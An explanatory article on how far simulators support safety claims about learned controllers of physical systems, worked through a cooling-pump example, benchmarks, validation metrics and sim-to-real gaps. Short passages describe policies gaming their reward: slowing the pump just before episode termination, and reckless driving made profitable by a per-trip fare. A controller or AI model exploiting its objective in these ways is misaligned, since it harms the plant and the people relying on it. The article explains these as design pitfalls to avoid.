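# When a Simulator Can Support Safety Claims About Learned and Agentic Controllers of Physical Systems

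## Simulated test beds, controllers and the kinds of safety claim

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands to that system. A thermostat is a simple example. Engineers write many controllers by hand or derive them from equations, but some are now learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Agentic controllers are newer still, and use a language model to read the sensor values, reason about them and issue the commands. Control engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a cooling loop, a power grid, a vehicle or a robot arm with the objects around it.

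Before connecting a learned controller to a plant, people usually run it in a simulator, a program that computes how the plant would respond. How strongly a good result in simulation supports a safety claim about the real hardware depends on what the simulator gets right and on exactly what the claim is.

### The control loop

Take a pump that pushes cold water past a machine that gives off heat. The water arrives at 20 °C, and the machine must not exceed 40 °C. Once a second the controller reads a thermometer (the observation) and sets the pump speed $u$ somewhere between 0 and 1 (the action). The plant then responds according to

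$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q - h\,u\,(T - 20)$$

where $T$ is the machine's temperature, $Q$ the heat it produces in kilowatts, $C$ the heat needed to warm it by one degree, and $h$ the heat that the water carries off at full pump speed for each degree of difference. The thermometer gives a new reading and the loop goes round again.

In reinforcement learning the controller goes by the name of policy, and it learns from numbers computed at each step. One is the reward, here the electricity used, with a minus sign. Another is the cost: 1 for every second above 40 °C, otherwise 0. The share of seconds with a cost of 1 is the violation rate. (For other plants it may be the share of runs in which the limit breaks.)

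It would be simpler to subtract the cost from the reward and train on a single number. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against this. The designer would have to guess a price for each violation, and nobody can work out the right price before training. If it is too low, the policy learns to break the limit; if it is too high, it may learn nothing at all. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a fare per trip and pays a fine per collision, where a high enough fare makes reckless driving profitable. In constrained reinforcement learning, which Ray and colleagues propose as the standard, the designer picks an acceptable amount of cost $d$ and the algorithm finds the price:

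$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $J_r$ and $J_c$ are its expected total reward and cost.

The threshold $d$ usually bounds an average. In *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe when its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. Each step above the speed limit costs 1 in their speed-limit tasks, so a policy they call safe can break the limit for about two dozen steps in every episode.

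### From simulator to benchmark

A benchmark combines the simulator with a task, a starting state, a score and some controllers to compare against. Much of the field does this through Gymnasium, an open-source interface described by Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024). Each environment defines which observations and actions are valid. A reset function puts the plant into a starting state, and a step function carries out one action and returns the next observation and the reward. Simulated time advances only when the step function runs, so the simulated plant stays in the same state while the controller computes, whereas a real plant's state can keep changing.

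Small choices in the wrapper can change what a policy learns. Towers and colleagues distinguish termination, when the task is over, from truncation, when the episode reaches a time limit. After a termination, the learning algorithm counts all future reward as zero. In their example, a racing car whose episode terminates at the finish line loses nothing by crashing just beyond it. Similarly, if the pump's simulated day terminates at midnight, a policy can save electricity without penalty by slowing the pump in the last few minutes, because the resulting overheating would come after the episode ends.

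The choice of comparison controllers matters as much as the score. In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to release water from a simulated dam and tested it over 13 year-long episodes against four fixed rules. The policy avoided overflows much better than the rules did, but only one rule, which followed past demand, responded to anything. Of the other three, one was random, one always released the middle of the allowed range and one always released the maximum. Their policy for a battery in a small power grid earned more than the fixed rules, though results varied widely between episodes.

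Developers still have good reasons to start in simulation. Learning by trial and error requires many errors. Tomilin and colleagues train each policy for 500 million steps, which would take almost sixteen years on a real pump at one decision per second. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds that real-robot trials are hard to repeat exactly, and that the failures most worth studying, such as slipping objects and collisions, are rare and risky to stage.

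Simulation does not guarantee repeatability either. In *Using simulation*, Ryan, Fetcher and Imai tested a self-driving golf cart in an off-the-shelf virtual environment that processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute. The timing varied from test to test, and they could not reproduce their runs.

The shared test beds for this work are fairly recent. OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019, with 18 environments in which a simulated robot crosses a cluttered floor. The layout changes every episode, so memorising a path does not help. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) named nine difficulties of real systems and introduced the Real-World RL suite, which adds them as perturbations to standard simulated tasks. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) designed *safe-control-gym* to bring in control engineers. The suite exposes the plant's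 equations, injects repeatable disturbances and includes classical controllers as baselines. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released *Safety-Gymnasium*, a larger unified benchmark.

Some of these older test beds are still in use. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) rates safe-control-gym the most suitable environment and reports doubts about the reliability and reproducibility of several third-party environments.

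Benchmarks became more varied in 2025 and 2026. CRAX runs on graphics processors, and training on it is up to 200 times faster than on comparable older suites. Gym4ReaL models infrastructure such as dams and water networks, and another benchmark models the cooling plant of the Frontier supercomputer. *OopsieVerse* (2026) simulates the damage a robot arm does, *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) runs its benchmark on low-cost physical hardware, and *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026) covers recovery and safe upgrades in embodied agents.

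### Terms for judging a simulator

Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the plant in the respects that matter for a stated claim. So a pump simulator with accurate temperatures but a poor model of the motor has high fidelity for claims about the 40 °C limit and low fidelity for claims about the electricity bill.

Verification means checking that the software solves its equations correctly. For the pump, one would check that the computed temperature obeys the equation above and hardly changes when the time step is halved. A program can pass these checks even if its equations do not describe any real machine.

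Calibration means adjusting the model's parameters, such as $h$, until the outputs fit measured data. The NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, written for fluid dynamics, warns that calibration serves more to improve agreement with data than to assess error, and that it may make a code less general.

Validation compares the model's predictions with measurements not used to calibrate it. Suppose the real $h$ falls at low pump speeds. An engineer who fits a constant $h$ to a week of data from fast pumping will get a close match, and only new data from slow pumping will reveal the error. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation relative to the model's intended uses, so a simulator validated for one purpose may need further validation for another.

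The validation domain is the range of states, actions and conditions over which someone has compared the simulator with measurements. NASA also requires that the two agreed well, and distinguishes this domain from the wider one in which the program merely produces results. People make mistakes when they rely on results from the wider region. Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, recount how engineers used a program named Crater during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had struck the shuttle. The foam was 400 times larger than anything in the program's validated range. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the thickness of the heat-shield tile. The engineers knew that Crater overestimated damage in tests with small projectiles and that it left out the tile's denser lower layer, so they judged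 that the foam had not broken through. They used experience from inside the validation domain to correct a result far outside it.

Context of use is the simulator's role and scope in answering a specific question or making a specific decision. It covers what the simulator models and how people will use its results alongside any other evidence. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a presentation for the US Food and Drug Administration, Pathmanathan (2024) asks manufacturers to start from a question about the real world rather than the model, and rejects "Is the device safe?" as too broad. For the pump, a usable question would be "May this policy run unattended through the summer with an operator on call?" The context of use might then be to simulate the hottest days and test the real pump on ordinary ones.

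The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what a controller does in the simulator and what it does on the plant. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) measure it as $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, the difference in a policy's expected total reward, and distinguish it from differences between the simulated and real environments. They point out that a perfect replica of the plant is neither achievable nor necessary, since a robust policy can perform well despite differences between the environments.

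### Four claims

People use benchmark results to support claims of very different strength. From weakest to strongest:

1. The training software works.
2. Controller A is safer than controller B.
3. The violation rate on the hardware is about $x$.
4. The limit will not be broken under stated conditions.

The pump example shows how much these differ. Suppose the machine produces a steady 100 kW and the simulator uses $h = 10$, but deposits in the real plant's pipes have lowered $h$ to 9. Controller A has learned to save electricity by holding the pump at 0.52, and controller B holds it at 0.70. The temperature settles at $20 + Q/(hu)$. In the simulator that gives 39.2 °C for A and 34.3 °C for B, and neither ever breaks the limit. On the plant it gives 41.4 °C for A and 35.9 °C for B.

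The error in $h$ does not affect the claim about software, because the simulator only has to pose a problem of roughly the right kind. The computer scientist Nan Jiang describes this use in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (2025), written after a discussion about a wireless network. Jiang had proposed building a simulator, and a collaborator objected that modelling the reflected beams would be a huge research project. The collaborator had in mind a near-replica, good enough to train the policy that would run the network. Jiang wanted a rough sandbox (a "vibe simulator") for debugging the whole procedure, from data collection to final evaluation, after which the policy trained in it could be thrown away. Jiang calls the replica a "digital twin", a term that engineers often reserve for a simulator of one particular installation, tied to data from it.

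If the real project will have only logged data to learn from, a test in a sandbox must also use only logged data. A replica doesn't have this requirement because its purpose is to avoid that restriction. Jiang classes the standard robotics and game benchmarks as sandboxes, noting that nobody expects a policy trained on the usual simulated pendulum to control a real one.

The ranking claim also holds with the deposits, because B runs cooler than A with or without them. A simulator can get every temperature wrong and still rank the controllers correctly if its errors affect both about equally. The errors could be unequal if, for example, B switched the pump on and off in response to the thermometer, and the real thermometer had a one-minute lag that the simulator left out. The lag would not affect A, which runs the pump at constant speed, but it could send B over the limit.

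Published rankings are also weak evidence for this purpose because they mostly compare training methods. Tomilin and colleagues average over ten training runs per method, while a plant operator installs the controller from a single run. They also find that none of seven safe-learning methods performs best on all their tasks. In OpenAI's first Safety Gym comparison, a method that had looked strong in earlier work did worse than simpler ones. If rankings change between simulated tasks, it seems optimistic to assume without checking that they will hold on hardware.

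The pump simulator fails outright on the claim about the violation rate. Controller A's rate is 0 in the simulator but 1 on the plant once the machine has warmed up. A ten percent error in one parameter causes this difference, because a policy that saves electricity ends up close to the limit, where small errors matter most. Electricity use depends only on pump speed, so A's reward is identical in the simulator and on the plant, and the gap as Aljalbout and colleagues measure it is zero. A safety claim requires computing the same difference for the cost instead of the reward.

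A rate also depends on how often conditions such as hot days, sudden loads and worn parts occur. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives this as the reason real-world tests remain the gold standard, since a simulator with the wrong mix of conditions biases any guarantee computed from it. The simulator's scoring must also be right. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulated robot that gets credit for inserting a part to the correct depth even though the part would not have held in a real fixture. The same work describes how the feedback loop amplifies gaps of any kind. For example, a slightly wrong temperature leads to a slightly wrong pump speed, which then affects the next temperature.

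The last claim, that the limit will not be broken, requires a different kind of argument. Suppose engineers can establish that the machine never produces more than 100 kW and that $h$ never drops below 8. According to the equation, the temperature cannot rise at 40 °C as long as $h\,u \times 20 \ge Q$, which holds for every pump speed of at least $100/(8 \times 20) = 0.625$. A machine that starts below 40 °C and always pumps at least that fast will not exceed the limit. This proof covers every possible run and needs no simulation. It assumes that the equation has the right form, that the water arrives at 20 °C and that both bounds are true. If deposits bring $h$ down to 7, the proof no longer applies.

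In *No Free Checker*, a survey of some 150 ways of checking robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) also conclude that formal methods can give strong guarantees, but only when the criteria, state estimates and assumed dynamics accurately represent the task. Simulated runs alone cannot give such a guarantee, however detailed the simulator. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025), which uses a high-fidelity simulator to judge whether a policy is safe to deploy, states that its method gives no absolute guarantee. Here, it is more useful to run simulations to look for counterexamples. A single run that exceeded 40 °C while $Q$ and $h$ stayed within their bounds would show a mistake in the proof or the code.

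## What the simulator has to represent

The pump simulator so far has one equation and a perfect thermometer. A real cooling loop has a motor that takes time to speed up, wiring that comes loose, parts that wear out, and an emergency switch that cuts the power, and it has to run in hot weather. Leaving any of these out of the simulator can change the verdict on a controller.

The same pump example has 100 kW of heat, $h = 10$ and a limit of 40 °C, and the machine now has a heat capacity $C$ of 80 kJ per degree. Controller B holds the pump at 0.70, which keeps the machine at 34.3 °C.

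### Equations and contact

The pump equation is a lumped model, in which one number stands for the temperature of the whole machine. Lumped models run fast and need few parameters. Computational fluid dynamics instead divides the water and the metal into many small cells and calculates the flow and heat in each, which takes far more computation. A lumped model can't show hot spots. If little water reaches one corner, that corner can sit at 45 °C while the average stays at 38 °C, and the simulator records no problem with a controller that is slowly ruining the machine.

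Most robot simulators treat objects as rigid bodies that never bend, so they need an artificial rule for what happens when two of them touch. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), an audit of robot benchmarks, notes that physics engines approximate contact in different ways, and that breaking an object's shape into simple convex pieces adds more error. These errors can make a good controller perform badly in simulation. In the audit, a benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way as the policy under test, which suggests that the simulated physics was the cause.

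### The solver and its time step

A computer cannot follow the pump equation continuously. The simplest solver, Euler's method, works out the current rate of change and assumes that it holds for a short step $\Delta t$:

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + \frac{\Delta t}{C}\,\bigl(Q - h\,u_n\,(T_n - 20)\bigr)$$

Now let the pump lose power one second into a run and regain it six seconds later. Without cooling, the machine warms by $Q/C = 1.25$ °C per second. It climbs from 34.3 to 41.8 °C and spends about four and a half seconds above the limit. The simulated result depends on the step:

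| Time step | Highest simulated temperature | Limit broken? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | 34.3 °C | no |
| 4 s | 39.3 °C | no |
| 2 s | 41.8 °C | yes |
| 1 s | 41.8 °C | yes |

With the eight-second step, the solver samples the pump at 0 and 8 seconds, when it is running, and misses the outage. With the four-second step, one sample falls inside the outage, so the solver counts four seconds of lost cooling instead of the actual six.

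The remedy is to keep halving the step until the result stops changing (step-size refinement), which here happens at two seconds. This check should use the result in the safety claim. Between the rows of this table, the violation count rises from zero, while the machine's average temperature over a day would hardly change. The recording interval must also be short enough. A log with one entry every 15 seconds would show only 34.3 °C and then 38.0 °C, however small the solver's steps in between.

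A conservation check tests whether a simulation conserves the quantities that physics says it should. For the pump, the heat produced minus the heat carried away must equal the heat stored in the machine. *PhysCodeBench* (2026) runs such checks on simulations written by language models, allowing 5% error in momentum, free fall and energy. Over 102 mechanics cases, a team of cooperating models passed 81.4% of the checks, and the older model Claude 3.5 passed 35.3% on its own. A conservation check catches faulty physics, but it would not catch the missed outage, because the heat in the eight-second run balances correctly for a pump that never stopped.

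Engineers also check repeatability, which the self-driving golf cart's simulator lacked. Some widely used driving simulators have the same problem.

### Actuators and sensors

An actuator carries out the controller's command within limits and after a delay. Suppose the machine's heat jumps to 180 kW and controller B commands full pump speed. If the pump responds instantly, the temperature levels off at 38 °C. If the motor takes ten seconds to respond, the machine passes 40 °C after eight seconds. In a simulator with instant pumps, this controller would appear safe. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* gives a worse case from power grids, where a policy that has never encountered the real delay of a circuit breaker may switch several breakers in quick succession and cause a short circuit.

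Sensors add noise and sometimes drop out. A thermometer with a broken connection may keep sending its last value, so the controller reads a steady 34 °C while the machine heats up. In a simulator with perfect sensors, a policy that relies on one thermometer looks as safe as one that compares two.

The platform in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* uses real hardware for both of these layers. One computer runs the Atari game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. A second computer runs the controller, which watches the screen through a camera and plays through a device that imitates a keyboard. Each key press lasts 116 milliseconds, the average in a large study of typing. The game also keeps running while the controller decides, whereas the simulated version pauses.

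A policy trained in simulation for 10 million steps scored 11.6 in simulation and 0.02 on the physical platform, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1.

Most of that loss came from the camera. When only the image came through the camera, and the game still paused and took its actions directly from the program, the score had already fallen to 0.01. The camera picture was a little dim, blurry and distorted, but this would hardly trouble a human player. Policies trained on the physical set-ups from the start reached 0.65 with the camera alone and 0.49 on the full platform, although training took 19 days on the full platform, compared with about seven hours in the simulator. Shifting the cropped image by five pixels cut both scores to 0.02.

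The experiment covered one game, with one policy per set-up, and the simulated training used no varied or degraded images. A cooling controller reads a few numbers instead of a picture, so we can infer little about cooling plants from the size of the drop. The experiment also cannot show how much the delays would have hurt the simulation-trained policy, since the camera had already ruined its performance. Still, a score eleven times the human level did not predict how the policy would handle a layer that the simulator had left out.

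### Disturbances, faults and protective systems

Disturbances are outside influences that the controller cannot choose, such as the weather. If the water arrives at 26 °C on a hot day instead of 20 °C, controller B's machine settles at 40.3 °C. A simulator with the water temperature fixed at 20 °C would never show this.

The six-second power cut is a component fault. During the outage, controller B exceeds the temperature limit, while a more cautious controller that holds the pump at 0.90 starts from 31.1 °C, peaks at 38.6 °C and stays within the limit. In a simulator without faults, neither controller exceeds the limit and B uses less electricity, so B looks like the better choice. Omitting faults can also hide an advantage of learned controllers. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, concludes that policies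 trained over varied conditions degrade more gracefully than classical controllers when the system degrades.

Most plants also have protective systems that act independently of the controller. A trip shuts the equipment down when a measurement crosses a threshold, and an interlock blocks a command unless certain conditions hold. Without the trip, a simulated machine may climb to 60 °C and stay there for an hour, and the controller gets the blame for a violation that the real plant would have cut short. (A controller that sets off the trip every day is still a bad one, so the simulator should count trips as well.)

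Leaving out an interlock can have the opposite effect. Suppose an interlock prevents the pump motor from restarting within 30 seconds of stopping. A controller that saves electricity by switching the pump off for three seconds at a time works well in a simulator without the interlock. On the plant, the first pause lasts 30 seconds and the machine warms by 37.5 °C.

### The same controller in different simulators

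If such choices matter, two simulators of the same situation should sometimes give different results about whether a controller is safe. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested this with a pedestrian-detection system for cars and two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They reduced the scene to a car on a straight street with a pedestrian crossing from the right, and left the detection system unchanged. In each simulator, a search program looked for collisions and near misses in which the system failed to detect the pedestrian. The conditions that made these failures likely differed between the simulators, except that failures were likely above 72 km/h in both.

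The detection system ran too slowly to receive every message Pro-SiVIC sent, and about a fifth never arrived. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result.

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran a lane-keeping controller on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. They call a failure valid if it also occurs in the other simulators. When they searched for failures in a single simulator, 47% of those they found were valid, and searching in two at once raised this to 70%. Comparing simulators helps discard failures caused by the quirks of one program, but a valid failure may still not occur on the real car, because three simulators that all leave out the motor's delay will agree with one another and be wrong about the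 plant.

Results for robots are more mixed. In *PolySim* (2025), a policy trained in IsaacGym to make a humanoid robot imitate recorded movements succeeded every time there, but only 32% of the time in IsaacSim. A policy trained in a third simulator, Genesis, succeeded 72% of the time in IsaacSim and 4% of the time in IsaacGym. *UniLab* (2026) found much better transfer. Its policies for walking, dancing and a wall flip still succeeded 100% of the time when moved between two simulators, and only those for a shuttle run got noticeably worse.

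Part of the explanation may be that the settings matter as much as the engine. The final policies in *∇Mimic* (2026), also for humanoids, transferred between two engines with no measurable loss when both used the same robot model and settings. But within a single engine, turning on collisions between the robot's own limbs, so that an arm could no longer pass through a leg, lowered another policy's score from 0.87 to 0.75.

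Matching the settings does not remove every difference. *RFW-W* (2026) dropped 2,257 simulated objects in four physics engines, from three heights and in five orientations, with the same shapes and physical properties in each engine. It checked whether each object moved, turned or sank into the floor by more than a set amount. The result was the same in all four engines for only 81% of the objects. Results seem unlikely to match more often when a robot hand grips the same objects, because gripping involves many successive contacts.

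### The same test run twice

Sometimes a simulator gives different results when the same test is repeated. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated driving tests in five set-ups built on the open-source simulators CARLA and BeamNG. Depending on the set-up and the safety requirement, between 1% and 74% of tests passed in some runs and failed in others. In one test the car avoided a bicycle on the first run and hit it on another. Both runs looked like normal driving, so nobody could have discarded either as a glitch. Repeating each test and keeping the worst result uncovered between 12 and 888 more failures than running each test once.

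In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving system. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of safety violations changed between runs. Collisions with other vehicles, which are among the most important things to test, were among the counts that varied most. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied. The study used a different driving system and simpler roads for MetaDrive, so the two figures are not a fair comparison of the simulators.

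The cause may be fixable. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the runs first differed within the first three observations, which suggests that the differences start when the simulator sets up the scene. They then grow as the vehicles react to each other.

Some randomness is deliberate, such as traffic that behaves differently from one run to the next, and a fixed random seed makes it repeatable. Osikowicz and colleagues distinguish this from accidental variation, such as parallel parts of a program finishing in a different order. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds sources in the controller, including fluctuating computing times and generative policies that choose different actions from the same starting point. A test should keep the controller's variation because it would also occur on the physical system.

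Accidental variation in the simulator is harder to interpret. If a car crashes in two runs out of ten because of the order in which a processor finished its tasks, the 20% doesn't estimate how often the car would crash on a road. A single run without a crash isn't reassuring either, because four out of five runs would end that way.

### What counts as damage

Even a simulator that models motion accurately needs a rule for which motions are harmful. The pump's rule is crude because it gives a second at 41 °C the same penalty, 1, as a second at 60 °C. Many robot benchmarks have no such rule and only record whether the robot finished the task.

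*OopsieVerse* adds a damage model to two household-robot simulators. Every object, and the robot itself, starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever a load exceeds a threshold. For mechanical damage, the model splits the contact forces on a part into those along its acceleration, $F_\parallel$, as in an impact, and those across it, $F_\perp$, as in squeezing. The damage at each step is

$$d = \Lambda\,\max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\ 0)$$

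where $E$ is the load that the part can take, $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage builds up beyond it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two kinds of force. A paper cup, for instance, should have a high $\beta$, because it survives a fall better than a squeeze. Heat and liquids follow the same pattern, with a tolerated range and a rate of damage outside it. An object is only as healthy as its most damaged part.

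Counting damage as failure lowers the scores sharply. In one of the simulators, GR00T, a general-purpose robot policy from Nvidia, opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of attempts, but without damage in only 8%.

These figures depend heavily on the thresholds, which people set by hand for each object. A gripper that puts a weighted load of 12 on an egg reduces the egg's health if $E$ is 10, but not if $E$ is 15. The definition of safe completion also varies within *OopsieVerse*. The GR00T test allows no damage, while the tests of policies trained on human demonstrations allow any object to lose up to 5 points. *OopsieVerse* acknowledges that its formulas are approximations, and they do not calculate how a material cracks or burns. Only one of the two simulators tracks temperature and liquids, so in the other a robot can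 pour water over a laptop without damaging it.

On a real arm, a policy trained on demonstrations with the damaging episodes removed behaved unsafely in 15% of 20 trials, compared with 75% for a policy trained without damage information. People judged these trials by visible harm, such as spilled water or toppled bottles. This is some evidence for using the damage score to steer training, but it does not show that a health of 60 in the simulator corresponds to any particular state of a real bottle.

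### How much detail a claim needs

Simple simulators are useful because they run faster than detailed ones, which allows many more tests. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds for two automated driving systems. The simple simulators give the driving system the true positions of obstacles and use simplified vehicle motion. The detailed ones take between 1.8 and 4 times as long per test. Over 592 scenarios run in both, the verdicts agreed in 78.5% of cases for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Most of the disagreements were failures that the simple simulator missed.

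In a test where another car cuts in, a two-and-a-half-hour search in the faster, less detailed simulator covered about 610 scenarios but found no failures that could be reproduced in the detailed one. A search of the same length in the detailed simulator covered only 320 scenarios but found 129 failures on average.

Combining the two simulators worked best. *SimFusion* predicts from a scenario's settings whether they will agree, and uses the simpler one only when agreement looks likely. It found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of the detailed simulator. Baheri (2023), in *Exploring the role of simulator fidelity in the safety validation*, reports that a related method reduced computation by up to 24%, but warns that relying on the simpler simulator may make the failures it finds less trustworthy.

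A less detailed simulator is useful for finding failures, but passing its tests is weak evidence that there are none. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of the scenarios that had passed in such a simulator in a more detailed one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking test and 16% in a motorway test.

A detailed model can still be numerically inaccurate. The detailed emergency-braking runs advanced in steps of 0.15 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about two metres in that time, and the test counts as a failure if the moving car comes within one metre of the pedestrian. Unless the program also tracks the distance between car and pedestrian within each step, it could miss the closest approach. Refining a detailed model quickly increases the computation it needs. Halving the cell size in a three-dimensional fluid simulation gives eight times as many cells and usually requires half the time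 step, so the computation grows about sixteenfold. If there isn't enough computing time to refine the model until its result stops changing, a lumped model with a fine time step may be better evidence.

How much of this the simulator needs depends on the claim. The single pump equation was enough for debugging software and ranking constant-speed controllers, but a claim about the violation rate requires simulating whatever pushes the machine towards 40 °C, including hot days, slow motors and power cuts. It may not require a better model of the water's flow unless the machine has hot spots.

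A practical way to decide whether a simulator needs a feature is to switch it on and off and see whether the verdict changes. *∇Mimic* tested two features of its humanoid simulator this way. Raising the number of solver iterations from 10 to 100 had no measurable effect on the score, while simulating collisions between the robot's own limbs lowered it by 0.12. Based on these results, computing time is better used on those collisions than on extra solver iterations.

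## Checking the simulator against measured behaviour

A simulator can include slow motors, hot days and power cuts and still have the wrong numbers in its equations. In the pump simulator, engineers can't look up $h$, the heat the water carries off, or $C$, the heat capacity of the machine. They have to calibrate both against measurements and then validate the result.

### The steps of a validation

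For the claim that a controller keeps the machine below 40 °C, a validation goes as follows:

1. Choose the quantities that the claim depends on. Here they are the highest temperature and the time above 40 °C. The daily average and the electricity bill don't matter.
2. Split the measurements into two parts, by whole days or by operating condition. Readings a second apart are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the calibration data into the test.
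3. Calibrate $h$ and $C$ on the first part.
4. Predict the second part. The simulator gets the starting temperature and the recorded heat, water temperature and pump speed, and then runs without further correction.
5. Compare the predicted and measured values of the chosen quantities.
6. State the uncertainty. With a thermometer that is accurate to 0.5 °C, nobody can show that the simulator is accurate to 0.1 °C.

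People often skip the second step. In *A Virtual Testbed for Robust and Reproducible Calibration*, Zhan, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2023) report that building calibration studies have commonly used one dataset for everything.

The length of the prediction matters too. The machine's temperature one second from now is close to its temperature now, so a simulator that restarts from the latest reading every second will look accurate even if $h$ is badly wrong. In *The Smart Buildings Control Suite*, Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues (2024) start their building simulator from one set of readings and run it for a day, in 288 steps of five minutes. Their maps of the building show almost no error after an hour, but after a day the simulated rooms along the outer walls are visibly too cold.

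### Error measures and thresholds

Johra, Schaffer and colleagues (2023), in *Coherent description of 48 metrics to compare, validate and assess accuracy*, collected the error measures used in 259 papers on buildings. Three common ones are the root mean square error (RMSE), its coefficient of variation and the normalised mean bias error (NMBE). With $y_i$ for the measured values, $\hat y_i$ for the predicted ones and $\bar y$ for the measured average:

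$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i - y_i)^2}$$

$$\text{CV(RMSE)} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\bar y} \qquad\qquad \text{NMBE} = \frac{1}{n\,\bar y}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i - y_i)$$

RMSE gives the typical size of an error, with extra weight on large ones, and CV(RMSE) expresses it as a share of the average. NMBE keeps the sign of each error, so predictions that are too high cancel predictions that are too low. (Some authors subtract the other way round, which flips the sign.)

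ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, sets limits for these measures in its Guideline 14. For hourly data, the 2014 edition allows a CV(RMSE) of up to 30% and an NMBE within ±10%, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026). The current edition is *Measurement of Energy, Demand and Water Savings* (ASHRAE, 2023), but Jadhav and Liu used the 2014 limits because most published digital twin studies use them.

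The limits are so loose because of the guideline's purpose, which an ASHRAE (2025) addendum gives as measuring the energy, demand and water savings of conservation projects. Checking whether a new boiler has cut the gas bill requires the right total, and hourly errors can cancel out. For example, *Real-world and simulated thermal data from 960 residential multi-zone buildings* (2026) compares simulations of two test houses with 15 days of measurements from March 2025. The simulated total heating energy was off by 8.5% in one house and 6.9% in the other, both within the 10% limit. A simulated house that was too warm every afternoon and too cold every night could have the same error in its total.

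The limits make even less sense for a temperature. If the machine in the pump example averages 34.5 °C, a CV(RMSE) of 30% permits a typical error of more than 10 °C, and an NMBE of 10% permits a constant error of about 3.4 °C. Switching from Celsius to kelvin would also make both percentages about nine times smaller, because the same errors would be divided by a larger average. Johra and colleagues warn about this effect in energy data, where a higher average demand improves a model's CV(RMSE) even if the model is no better.

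### A model that passes and misses every peak

Suppose that a worn contact causes the six-second power cut described earlier every ten minutes, so that controller B's machine keeps climbing to 41.8 °C and spending about four and a half seconds above the limit. The simulator has no power cuts in it and predicts a steady 34.3 °C all day. With one reading per second, the comparison comes out like this:

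| Measure | Result | Guideline 14 limit (hourly data) |
|---|---|---|
| CV(RMSE) | 2.5% | 30% |
| NMBE | −0.5% | ±10% |
| Largest error | 7.5 °C | none |
| Time above 40 °C per day | predicted 0, measured 11 minutes | none |

The simulator passes easily, although the machine exceeds the limit 144 times a day and the simulator predicts none of these breaches. Its CV(RMSE) is about the same as the 2.0 to 2.7% that Jadhav and Liu report for their model of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling, so a CV(RMSE) this low can't by itself show that a model predicts short peaks correctly. Hourly averages would not show the problem at all, because every one would be 34.5 °C.

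Choosing the simulator with the lower RMSE can mean rejecting the one that gets the violation rate right. For example, a second simulator might include the power cuts and produce peaks of the right height and length, but always a minute late. It gets the violation rate right, but its RMSE is 1.2 °C, against 0.85 °C for the simulator without any peaks, because it is wrong twice per power cut, once when the real peak comes and once when its own does.

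For a safety claim, it is better to compare simulated and measured values for the highest temperature in each event, the number of times the machine crosses the limit and the time it spends above the limit. The maximum absolute error is also worth reporting. Of the 259 papers that Johra and colleagues reviewed, only seven reported it, while 218 compared curves by eye.

### Why normal operation reveals so little

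Most of the measurements engineers have are closed-loop records, taken during the plant's ordinary operation with the existing controller running. Even years of these records can contain very little information, because the controller keeps the plant's behaviour from varying much.

A year of records from controller B, without power cuts, would show the pump at a speed of 0.70 and the machine at 34.3 °C throughout. The pump equation with $h = 10$ would fit these records perfectly, but nobody could tell from them whether $h$ falls to 9 at a speed of 0.52. The energy-saving controller A runs the pump at that speed, and such a drop would push the machine over the limit.

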